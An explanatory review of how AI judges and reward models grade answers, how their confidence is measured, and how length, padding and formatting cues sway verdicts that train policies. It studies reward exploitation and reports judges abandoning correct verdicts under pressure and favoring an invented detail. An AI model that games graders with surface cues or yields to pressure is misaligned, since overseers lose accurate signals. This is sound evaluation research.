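# Which surface features make AI judges confident, and whether trained models learn to exploit them

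## How AI judges give verdicts and how their confidence is measured

An AI judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. A developer gives it a question, one or two answers and instructions, and it returns a score or names the better answer. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers now use AI judges to rank models on benchmarks, to pick the best of several drafts and to train new models. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Some developers instead grade the policy's answers with a reward model, which is trained on many recorded preferences to give each answer a single number.

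Ideally a verdict depends only on how good the answers are, but it can also depend on surface cues, which are features such as length, bullet points or the order of the answers that can change while the quality stays the same. These cues can also affect how confident the judge is, which matters because some training methods give more weight to confident verdicts. Most studies record only which answer wins, not how confident the judge was.

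### Scoring one answer, comparing two

Judges work in two main formats. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines both formally. In single-answer scoring, the judge receives an instruction and one answer and returns a number, from 0 to 9 in the paper's experiments. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same instruction and returns "1", "2" or "tie".

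Some studies mix formats. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked for a winner and a strength of preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (decisive). In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had their judge check an answer against a list of criteria and give each criterion a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10.

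The format affects how often the judge ties two answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs in both formats. Scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, while comparing the two directly produced ties on 3.9%. In the study's main benchmark, the judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so close answers often got the same score. Direct comparison isn't always better, though. When GPT-4.1-mini picked the best of four answers, separate scores achieved 26.2% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick, while a full round of pairwise comparisons achieved 12.3%.

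### From verdict to training signal

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from pairs in which someone has marked one answer as preferred. That someone was originally a human; an AI judge can fill the same role. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. For one pair the loss, which training tries to make small, is

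$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to this prompt, and π_ref(y) is the frozen copy's probability, so h(y) measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The constant β controls how close the policy must stay to the frozen copy. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

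In this formula, the judge determines only which answer takes the place of y_w. A verdict given with little confidence counts as much as one given with certainty, unless the developer adds a confidence weight, as in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no fixed pairs. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge or reward model scores each, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The size of the push is the advantage:

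$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is the reward of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 10 give the last answer an advantage of about 1.73, and so do scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1. If four answers are equally good and a surface cue earns one of them an extra tenth of a point, GRPO pushes the model toward that answer as hard as it would toward a far better one.

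When every score in a group is the same, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Coarse verdicts make this more common. Zhang and colleagues found that 0–10 ratings produced fewer tied rewards than true-or-false verdicts in all eight of their training settings, and policies trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) addresses this with pairwise verdicts. The judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is the sum of its results, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. This takes n(n−1)/2 calls to the judge for a group of n answers, or 28 for a group of eight.

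A judge's confidence can also affect a GRPO reward without anyone adding a weight for it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's expected score to get finer rewards than whole numbers from 0 to 9. The expected score is the sum of each possible score multiplied by the probability the judge gives it. Suppose a judge's most likely score is 8 for two different answers. If it puts 0.9 on 8 and 0.1 on 7 for the first answer, the reward is 7.9. If it puts 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 7 for the second, the reward is 7.6. The policy therefore learns to favor the answer the judge was surer about, even though both have the same most likely score.

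### Five measures of confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers can measure a judge's confidence as the probability of "A" or "B" at the point where it names the winner. Xie and colleagues did this with six general-purpose judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots. Average confidence was 0.797 when judges compared two answers and 0.654 when they scored one. They suggest that a judge is less certain without a second answer to compare. Part of the gap may also arise because a score can spread its probability over ten options and a comparison over only three.

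Token probabilities are becoming harder to use as a measure of confidence. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models didn't provide them and OpenAI's reasoning models hid them while reasoning was on. GPT-4.1-mini did provide them in the paper's tests, where it wrote its verdicts in a structured data format, but at least 99.4% of the values were above 0.999, which is too uniform to separate sure verdicts from unsure ones.

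One measure of confidence is the **score margin passed through a sigmoid**. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the standard Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that A wins at σ(r_A − r_B). Reward models are trained to fit this formula, so the sigmoid of their margin estimates a probability. A prompted judge's scores aren't fitted this way, and the result depends on the scale. Scores of 8 and 7 on a ten-point scale give 0.73, while the same scores written as 80 and 70 give 0.99995. Anyone using this measure with a prompted judge therefore has to choose a scaling factor first.

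A developer can measure a judge's confidence by asking the judge to state it as a percentage or a rating. Landesberg tried asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and asking how probable it is that answer A is better than answer B. This method works with any model, but *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, points out that the stated figures tend to be too high.

**Agreement across repeated runs or swapped orders.** The developer asks the judge the same question several times, or swaps the order of the answers, and measures how often the verdicts agree. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, sampled ten verdicts per pair and took the share that went to the most common one. Zhang and colleagues ran each judgment five times and took the share of the ten possible pairs of runs that agreed. When five runs split four to one, the first formula gives 0.8 and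 the second gives 0.6.

In the swap test, the judge sees the same pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The verdict passes if the judge picks the same answer both times. If it picks the same position both times, position decided at least one of the verdicts. Swapping is a good check for position effects, but it can't catch a judge that always prefers the longer answer, because that judge will pick the same answer in either order.

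**Agreement among several judges** measures confidence as the share of models that back the verdict when they all judge the same pair. In *Jagged Judges*, which tested nine models, the strength of the majority was the best inexpensive predictor of which verdicts would change when someone challenged the judge. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, because models can share a bias. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement only weakly predicted correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

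An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A judge compares two answers to the question of why bread goes stale faster in a refrigerator. Answer A explains it in 80 words, while Answer B takes 200 words and uses headings. The judge sees A first, writes a short explanation and names B the winner.

| Measure | What happened | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | "B" has 0.98 after the explanation | 0.98 |
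| Score margin through a sigmoid | B scores 8 and A scores 7 out of 10 | 0.73 |
| Stated percentage | The judge writes "65%" | 0.65 |
| Repeated runs, same order | 9 of 10 runs choose B | 0.90 |
| Repeated runs, both orders | 9 of 10 choose B, then 3 of 10 after the swap | 0.60 |
| Several judges | 2 of 5 judges choose B | 0.40 |

The token probability is higher than the repeat rate because it is measured after the judge has written an explanation in favor of B, while a fresh run may produce a different explanation. Swapping the answers shows that much of the 0.90 came from B's place at the end of the prompt. A developer who keeps only pairs above 0.8 would train on this pair under two of the six rows and discard it under the other four. If the panel of five were the judge, the label would change to A.

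### Verdict bias, confidence bias and calibration

Three different things can go wrong here, and studies often blur them.

Verdict bias means that a cue changes which answer wins or what score an answer gets. For example, a judge might prefer answer A to answer B, then switch to B after someone adds two sentences of filler to B.

Confidence bias means that a cue changes how sure the judge is, whether or not the winner changes. Suppose a judge prefers B with a confidence of 0.70, and someone breaks B's text into bullet points without changing the words. The judge still prefers B, and now does so with a confidence of 0.90. A study that counts wins would show no effect, but a training method that uses confidence as a weight would treat the two versions differently. A cue can also change the winner without changing the confidence, for example by moving the judge from 0.55 in favor of A to 0.55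 in favor of B.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and it can occur without a surface cue. A judge that reports 0.90 confidence on each of 100 pairs but gets 70 right is overconfident, even if it is equally overconfident about long and short answers.

The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, counting fuller bins for more:

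$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

B_m is the set of verdicts in bin m, M is the number of bins and n is the total number of verdicts. If a judge gives 100 verdicts, they might fall into two bins. One bin has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 48 (80%) are correct. The other has 40 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.65, of which 26 (65%) are correct. The error is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

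The result depends on where the bins begin and end, so Radharapu and colleagues relied mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which adds up the gaps along the whole range of confidence without using bins.

A more serious limitation of calibration error is that it can hide overconfidence tied to a surface cue such as length. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, each with a confidence of 0.80. It is right in 70% of the 50 verdicts where it chose the longer answer and in 90% of the 50 where it chose the shorter one. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the calibration error is zero, yet the judge is overconfident when it picks the longer answer. To detect this, the verdicts have to be split by cue before calibration is measured.

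### Why a correlation with length proves little

A study might find that a judge is more confident when the winning answer is much longer than the losing one. This correlation could come from a bias toward length, or from a real difference in quality, since longer answers often contain more useful material and a judge should be more confident when one answer is clearly better.

In the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one built to be of higher quality 99.3% of the time, so no statistic can separate a preference for length from a preference for quality in that data. Treating all length as bias also causes problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred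 the longer answer.

One partial remedy is to compare accuracy across two groups of pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is correct. A large positive difference suggests that the judge favors longer answers. But the two groups contain different questions, and one group may be easier.

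Another option is to equalize length. Zarei and colleagues collected four models' summaries of 200 news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judges chose a winner. They then made the models revise their summaries to a fixed length, which cut the average gap from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. This is good evidence that length, or something correlated with it, caused many of the verdicts. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, because shortening a summary can also remove content.

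A matched comparison changes one cue and tries to hold everything else constant. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, designed so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, and it ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, so that the longer one really was better, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. If the padding in the first set left quality unchanged, Llama's preference there can't be explained by the longer answers being better. That assumption is open to question, because a reader might reasonably find the padded answers worse, in which case Claude's slight preference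 for the shorter ones is not a bias.

These length results from Zarei and colleagues and from Soumik concern verdicts. To test for confidence bias, a researcher would show the judge the same pair before and after the edit and record its confidence in the same answer both times. If confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.85 after padding that adds no information, and repeated runs rule out chance, the padding explains the increase.

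## Observational studies: whether judge confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones

Training methods that give confident verdicts more weight rely on those verdicts being right more often. Researchers can check this without editing any answers by collecting a judge's verdicts on questions where they already know the better answer, then comparing how confident it was when right and when wrong. In most of these studies the difference is small, and the judge is far more confident than its accuracy justifies.

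### Token probabilities on search results

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, ran a direct test with judges that rate how well a passage answers a search query. They used four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and two public search benchmarks, the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Human assessors had already graded each passage from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

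In the pairwise test, the human grades put one passage in a higher class than the other. The judge saw the pair in both orders and had to pick a passage each time. If it picked a different passage after the swap, the researchers recorded a tie. These are the results on the 2019 benchmark:

| Judge | Verdict changed with order | Correct when both orders agreed | Confidence when correct | Confidence when wrong |
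|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 89.5% | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 84.7% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 87.8% | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 92.7% | 0.974 | 0.946 |

Confidence here is the probability of the verdict token. The last two columns cover only pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. On the 2020 benchmark, the gaps ranged from 0.001 for Llama to 0.020 for Mistral and Qwen.

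In about 75% of the tied pairs, the judge's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders, although one of its two verdicts had to be wrong. The judges tied nearly a third of the pairs that set a top-graded passage against an irrelevant one, so not all ties were close calls. Since exactly one order gives the right verdict on a tied pair, Gemma picked the better passage in about 72% of its individual verdicts on the 2019 benchmark.

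The results were similar when the judges scored passages one at a time. On the four-grade scale, they gave a higher grade than the human assessors in 45% to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5% to 12%. Gemma's average confidence on the 2019 data was 0.987 when it correctly labeled a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so incorrectly.

In Yu and colleagues' study, Qwen's average distance from full confidence was 0.026 when it was right and 0.054, about twice as much, when it was wrong. They conclude that confidence isn't a useful signal of reliability, but their averages support a narrower claim. The raw probabilities would make poor training weights, because multiplying one example by 0.974 and another by 0.946 treats them almost identically. Ranking the verdicts by confidence might still put more errors near the bottom, though averages can't show how well such a ranking would work.

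The swap test did much better on the same judges. When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, that verdict was right 85% to 93% of the time, and when the two verdicts differed, each had an even chance of being right. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about reliability by running the judge again with the passages reversed, even where the token probability was nearly constant.

### Overconfidence and separation are different problems

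Larger judges are overconfident too. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. When the judges stated their confidence, the expected calibration error was about 12 percentage points for the two best models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, 39 points for GPT-4o and 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o's error was also high when confidence was measured with repeated runs (47 points) or token probabilities (45 points).

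Most of that spread seems to come from differences in accuracy. If a judge is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o all had an average stated confidence of about 89%, even though their accuracies were 77%, 63% and 50%.

The worst results call for some caution because Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, while random guessing between two answers would get 50%. The scoring probably also counted some inconsistent verdicts as errors, such as those that changed with the order of the answers. That would make the calibration error larger than for single verdicts.

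The confident end of the scale matters most when filtering training data. Tian and colleagues propose the TH-Score, which covers only verdicts with very high or very low confidence and is higher when a judge has many of them and gets them right. With a cutoff of 10 points from either end of the scale, Qwen3-235B scored 17.5 and Mistral-Nemo scored −11.6. A negative score means that fewer than half of those verdicts were correct, so a filter that kept them would have done worse than chance.

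How the developer obtains the judge's confidence also matters. Landesberg compared two methods on 490 pairs: asking the judge for the probability that answer A is better, and reading that probability from the verdict token. The table groups the pairs by the probability each method gave and shows how often answer A was better according to the reference labels.

| Range of probability for A | Average when asked | A was better | Average from token | A was better |
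|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error across the five rows was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. The second figure probably understates the error, because the average counts every row equally and most token probabilities fell in the first and last rows, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37. Landesberg suggests that requiring a single-letter answer makes a judge very confident in that letter, while asking for a probability makes it account for uncertainty.

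Although the judge was badly overconfident, the token probabilities in this table show that it was somewhat more accurate when it was surer. In the first and last rows, where it was surer, the answer it favored was the better one about 69% and 61% of the time. In the second and fourth rows, which contained few pairs, that fell to about 43% and 36%.

Researchers measure this second property, separation, with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still have no separation. For example, a judge that is right on 70% of pairs and reports 70% confidence on every one has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

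Radharapu and colleagues provide both statistics for a method that measures a judge's confidence with a linear probe. The probe is a small regression model that takes the judge's internal activations at the last token and outputs a probability that the verdict is correct. The researchers trained a probe for each judge on verdicts with known answers, using the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) as the loss.

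On JudgeBench, which was not part of the training data, the probes had lower calibration error than stated confidence for all six of the study's main judges (0.05 to 0.14, versus 0.11 to 0.26). On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the probes did worse than stated confidence for all six. The researchers attribute this to judges being right so often on easy pairs that their usual high confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probes still give lower confidence.

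The probes improved separation much less than calibration. Across seven judges on JudgeBench, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 for token probabilities, from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence and from 0.52 to 0.71 for the probes. With Llama 70B as the judge, the probe cut calibration error from 0.145 to 0.077 but left AUROC at 0.58. The confidence figures became more realistic, but wrong verdicts didn't become much easier to identify. This seriously limits confidence weighting, because lowering every weight by the same proportion doesn't change which examples have the most influence.

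A probe could also learn a surface cue. If longer answers were more often correct in its training data, it might raise its estimate whenever the judge picked the longer answer. Radharapu and colleagues do not establish which features their probes use.

A developer may also care about how bad a mistake would be. On 500 prompts, Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score. The intervals were too narrow and contained the reference value only 74% of the time. Their width barely correlated with whether the judge picked the wrong answer (0.08), but among wrong picks it correlated moderately with how much worse the chosen answer was (0.34).

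### Verdicts under repetition and challenge

Stability is another way to look at confidence, since a judge with good grounds for a verdict should give it again. *Jagged Judges* tested the stability of verdicts from nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 14 tasks included deciding whether content was unsafe and whether a text was AI-written. The study recorded whether verdicts changed, but did not measure token probabilities or stated confidence.

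The researchers first tested trivial changes: repeating the question, adding 64 random characters to the instructions, or reversing the order of two opposing arguments. On average across these tests, each judge changed 2% to 9% of its verdicts.

Then the researchers argued with the judges for up to ten turns. One scripted challenge falsely claimed that independent reviewers all disagreed with the verdict. On the seven tasks with yes-or-no verdicts, it changed an average of 25% to 71% of the nine judges' verdicts, depending on the task. When another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, the averages ranged from 62% to 91% across all 14 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts under trivial changes, the fewest of any judge, but 44% under sustained pressure. A high rate of agreement across repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a verdict would hold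 up against an objection.

The study describes this pressure as mostly harmful, because 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges, and 70% under adaptive ones, moved away from the correct label. Those shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges were right at the start. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, 75 of them right, and pressure changes 40. If 60% of the changes are for the worse, the judge changes 24 of its 75 right verdicts and 16 of its 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls, but its wrong verdicts were twice as likely to change as its right ones, so instability would be a useful warning of error. If only 50 of the verdicts had been right at the start, the same number of changes in each direction would mean that right verdicts were more likely to change than wrong ones.

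*Jagged Judges* found that the size of the majority among its nine judges was the best low-compute predictor of which verdicts would change. Majority size had an average correlation of 0.59 with stability under pressure, compared with 0.42 for agreement across repeated runs and 0.37 for agreement after reordering. The researchers deliberately chose borderline items, which made verdicts change more often. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the rates of change under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

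### Length and confidence

None of the results so far shows what makes a judge confident. Length is an obvious candidate, but Yu and colleagues tested its effect only on relevance grades, not on confidence. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize passages, expand them, and rewrite them in the active and passive voice. They kept only the versions that the same model classified as preserving the meaning.

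All four judges gave summaries lower grades, which could reflect a bias against short passages or a loss of details that the automatic check missed. Expansion raised the grades of passages that had started low and sometimes lowered those of passages that had started high. Part of this pattern may come from the design, because the researchers sampled passages by the judge's original grade. Even random changes would produce some of it, since a grade of 0 can only rise and a grade of 3 can only fall. Active and passive versions had nearly identical effects.

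Another cue had a larger effect on some judges. When the researchers put the search query, such as "do goldfish grow", at the start of irrelevant passages, Gemma graded most of them perfectly relevant. Mistral and Qwen changed their grades much less. All these results show verdict bias, but they don't show whether the judges also became more confident.

Two studies come closer to that question by using unedited answers. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six models on medical data and had judges compare each one with the model it started from on 516 clinical questions. They also compared two of the six with Google's MedGemma, and included one of those comparisons in their analysis of length. For two of the judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, they correlated the preference margin (how strongly the judge favored one answer) with the logarithm of the ratio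 of the two answers' word counts.

The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.19, so length accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the margin in every case. Longer answers from OLMo-2-32B and EuroLLM-22B got stronger preferences from both judges, while longer answers from EuroLLM-9B got weaker ones. The trained EuroLLM-9B typically wrote almost four times as much as its starting model, and 58 of its answers broke off at the length limit, which may be why extra length counted against it.

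This margin is an imperfect measure of confidence because it reflects which answer the judge favored as well as how strongly. A judge that was equally sure of every verdict but chose longer answers more often would also produce a positive correlation. To isolate confidence, the researchers would have to take the margin's absolute value and check whether it is larger when the winning answer is the longer one.

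The second study suggests that judges can be less confident about longer answers, if agreement among judges is the measure of confidence. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, had two panels of five judges, one of large open models and the other of small ones, decide whether AI agents' submissions met specific criteria, mostly on science and mathematics tasks. Submissions averaged about 1,460 characters when a panel was unanimous, 1,790 when one judge dissented and 2,305 when the panel split three to two.

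The pattern was weaker after Looram and colleagues adjusted for the panel, the AI system that wrote the submission, and differences between individual criteria. In their model, an increase of one standard deviation in log length multiplied the odds of greater disagreement by 1.10 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.47). That is compatible with a modest increase, no effect or a slight decrease. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that longer answers make judges more confident.

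The two studies also differ in design. The medical study compares the lengths of two answers to the same question, while the panels judged one submission at a time. A long submission may therefore be a response to a hard task, on which judges would disagree at any length. In other settings, long answers may be easier to judge. Landesberg found that the judge was right 72.8% of the time on long answers and 63.7% on short ones, with no systematic length bias in its errors. If that judge was also more confident about long answers, some of the extra confidence was justified.

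Neither study deliberately varied answer length, so neither can separate these explanations. Some judges may also be more confident about answers from their own model family, and Gemma-4-31B judged models built on Gemma 3 in some of the medical comparisons. The calibration figures from Tian and colleagues, Landesberg, and Radharapu and colleagues can't separate the explanations either, because they pool verdicts for longer and shorter answers.

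### Do results from small models apply to frontier judges?

Some of the weaknesses that Yu and colleagues found are probably much smaller in frontier models. Their four judges changed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order changed, while the nine judges in *Jagged Judges* changed at most 9% under trivial changes, including reordering. The tasks differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Looram and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with a panel of small models and a panel of large ones judging the same submissions. The small models split three to two on 30.7% of decisions on average, and the large ones on 8.9%.

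A more capable model isn't always a better judge, though. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared several judges with clinicians on 576 pairs where the clinicians were unanimous. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the clinicians on 65.5% of pairs, less than every open model tested. Gemma-4-31B agreed on about 76%.

Commercial models may well have near-constant token probabilities too. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern in the *VERDI* tests, and GPT-4o was about equally overconfident whether its confidence was measured by token probability or by repeated runs. For frontier models whose token probabilities are unavailable, developers have to rely on stated confidence or on agreement between runs or models. In the JudgeBench comparison, even the best-calibrated judges' stated confidence was off by about 12 points, and it is unclear whether the error is larger when the winning answer is longer.

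## Editing experiments: length, formatting and hedging

In an editing experiment, a researcher changes one surface cue in an answer, such as its length, without changing the content, then has the judge evaluate the answer again. If verdicts change more often than they do when the judge re-evaluates the unedited answer, the edit caused the extra changes.

The result depends on which answer the researcher edits. If the researcher lengthens the worse of two answers, a judge biased toward length will make more mistakes, while lengthening the better answer will reduce them. Editing both answers can show whether verdicts are stable, but not whether the judge favors the new style, because both answers have it.

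It is also hard to change only one feature of an answer. Researchers usually have a language model do the editing, and a model told to lengthen an answer may also correct its grammar or add facts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed this by rewriting each answer twice. For length, for example, GPT-4o expanded the original answer, then shortened the expanded version. The judge compared the two rewrites, not the original, so both carried traces of GPT-4o's editing, though they could still differ in content.

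Nearly all of these experiments record only verdicts. The partial exceptions are a study of reasoning chains and a measurement of reward margins.

### Padding an answer

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 2,092 questions on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. Each question comes with a correct answer and a flawed one, in which GPT-4o inserted a single error, such as an invented fact or a reversed cause and effect. For the length test, GPT-4o expanded the flawed answer to about twice its length while keeping the error. For a separate style test, it made the wording more formal and authoritative without changing the length by more than 20%.

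| Judge | Verdict changed after polishing | Verdict changed after padding | Correct both before and after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 33.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9% | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 15.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 12.9% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 12.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 92.9% |

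Padding changed only slightly more of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts than polishing did, so this judge shows little sign of a length effect. GPT-4o chose the correct answer in about 92% of the unedited pairs, but it was right both before and after padding in only 62%, so padding turned roughly 30% of its verdicts from right to wrong. The results fit Soumik's smaller padding test, in which Llama 3.3-70B leaned toward longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly away from them.

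Judges may make these mistakes because they prefer longer answers, or because they overlook an answer's one error when it takes up a smaller share of a text twice as long. The planted errors were also fairly easy for strong judges to spot. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the flawed answers instead, on a sample of 200 questions, the judges' accuracy on factual errors fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Strong judges may resist padding less well when errors are harder to spot, but that sample had no padded versions to test this.

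In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened the correct answer instead and tested five reward models. For each arithmetic word problem, Llama-3.1-8B wrote an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is verbose.

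Length affected all five models, but not in the same direction. An older model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths. It chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was verbose, so it was rewarding length rather than correct arithmetic. Several newer models penalized verbosity, sometimes enough to choose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

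A correlation between reward and length can be misleading. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a wide range of prompts and answers, the rewards given by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, rose with length (rank correlation 0.27). From this alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model favored long answers, but it was among the models that penalized verbosity in the arithmetic test.

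Fein and colleagues also edited the models themselves. A reward model turns each answer into a list of internal numbers, h, and computes the reward from that list. The researchers averaged h over verbose answers, subtracted the average over concise answers, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gave a direction p that tracks verbosity. They then removed that direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

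With α = 1, the new list has no component along p. Removing that component substantially reduced the accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Because the intervention didn't change the text, the smaller gap is good evidence that a signal related to verbosity was affecting the reward.

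Most chat questions have no right answer, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' preferences with people's. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and collected three human judgments on each pair of rewritten answers. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1% on average. When prompted as judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also disagreed with people especially often about length.

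These reward models favored length, while several that Fein and colleagues tested penalized it. The models that penalized length are newer, which might explain the difference, but the tasks also differ, and a model might penalize extra words in a calculation but not in a chat answer. Either way, a developer can't assume that a reward model has the usual bias toward length, or that a correction designed for one model will suit another.

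### Longer or more informative

Padding makes an answer longer without adding much information, whereas answers that are naturally long usually contain more information too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tries to separate length from information for judges that compare answers to a question about an image. The study groups existing answer pairs instead of editing them. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. The researchers then measured how much each judge's accuracy differed between pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they had preferred the less informative one. They call this difference informativeness bias.

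As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a difference of 59.0 points. The corresponding difference for length was 32.9 points. On a version of the benchmark where the two answers were nearly equal in length, informativeness bias was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o, 40.2 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In one example, a user asks for the name of a park, which can't be determined from the picture. One answer admits this, and the other invents a name. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model replied that the name couldn't be determined when asked the question directly. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this benchmark only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

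Some of the 59 points may not be bias. When people prefer the less informative answer, it is usually because the more informative one contains a mistake, and finding that mistake requires looking carefully at the image. These pairs may therefore be harder for any judge. GPT-4o also labeled which answers were informative, so the labels may reflect its own preferences, but that can't fully explain the gap because judges from other developers showed large gaps too.

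A judge might ignore repetition and filler but still reward a specific, false detail. A padding test could miss this, and equalizing the length of answers before judging them would then remove only part of the bias.

### Showing the judge a reasoning chain

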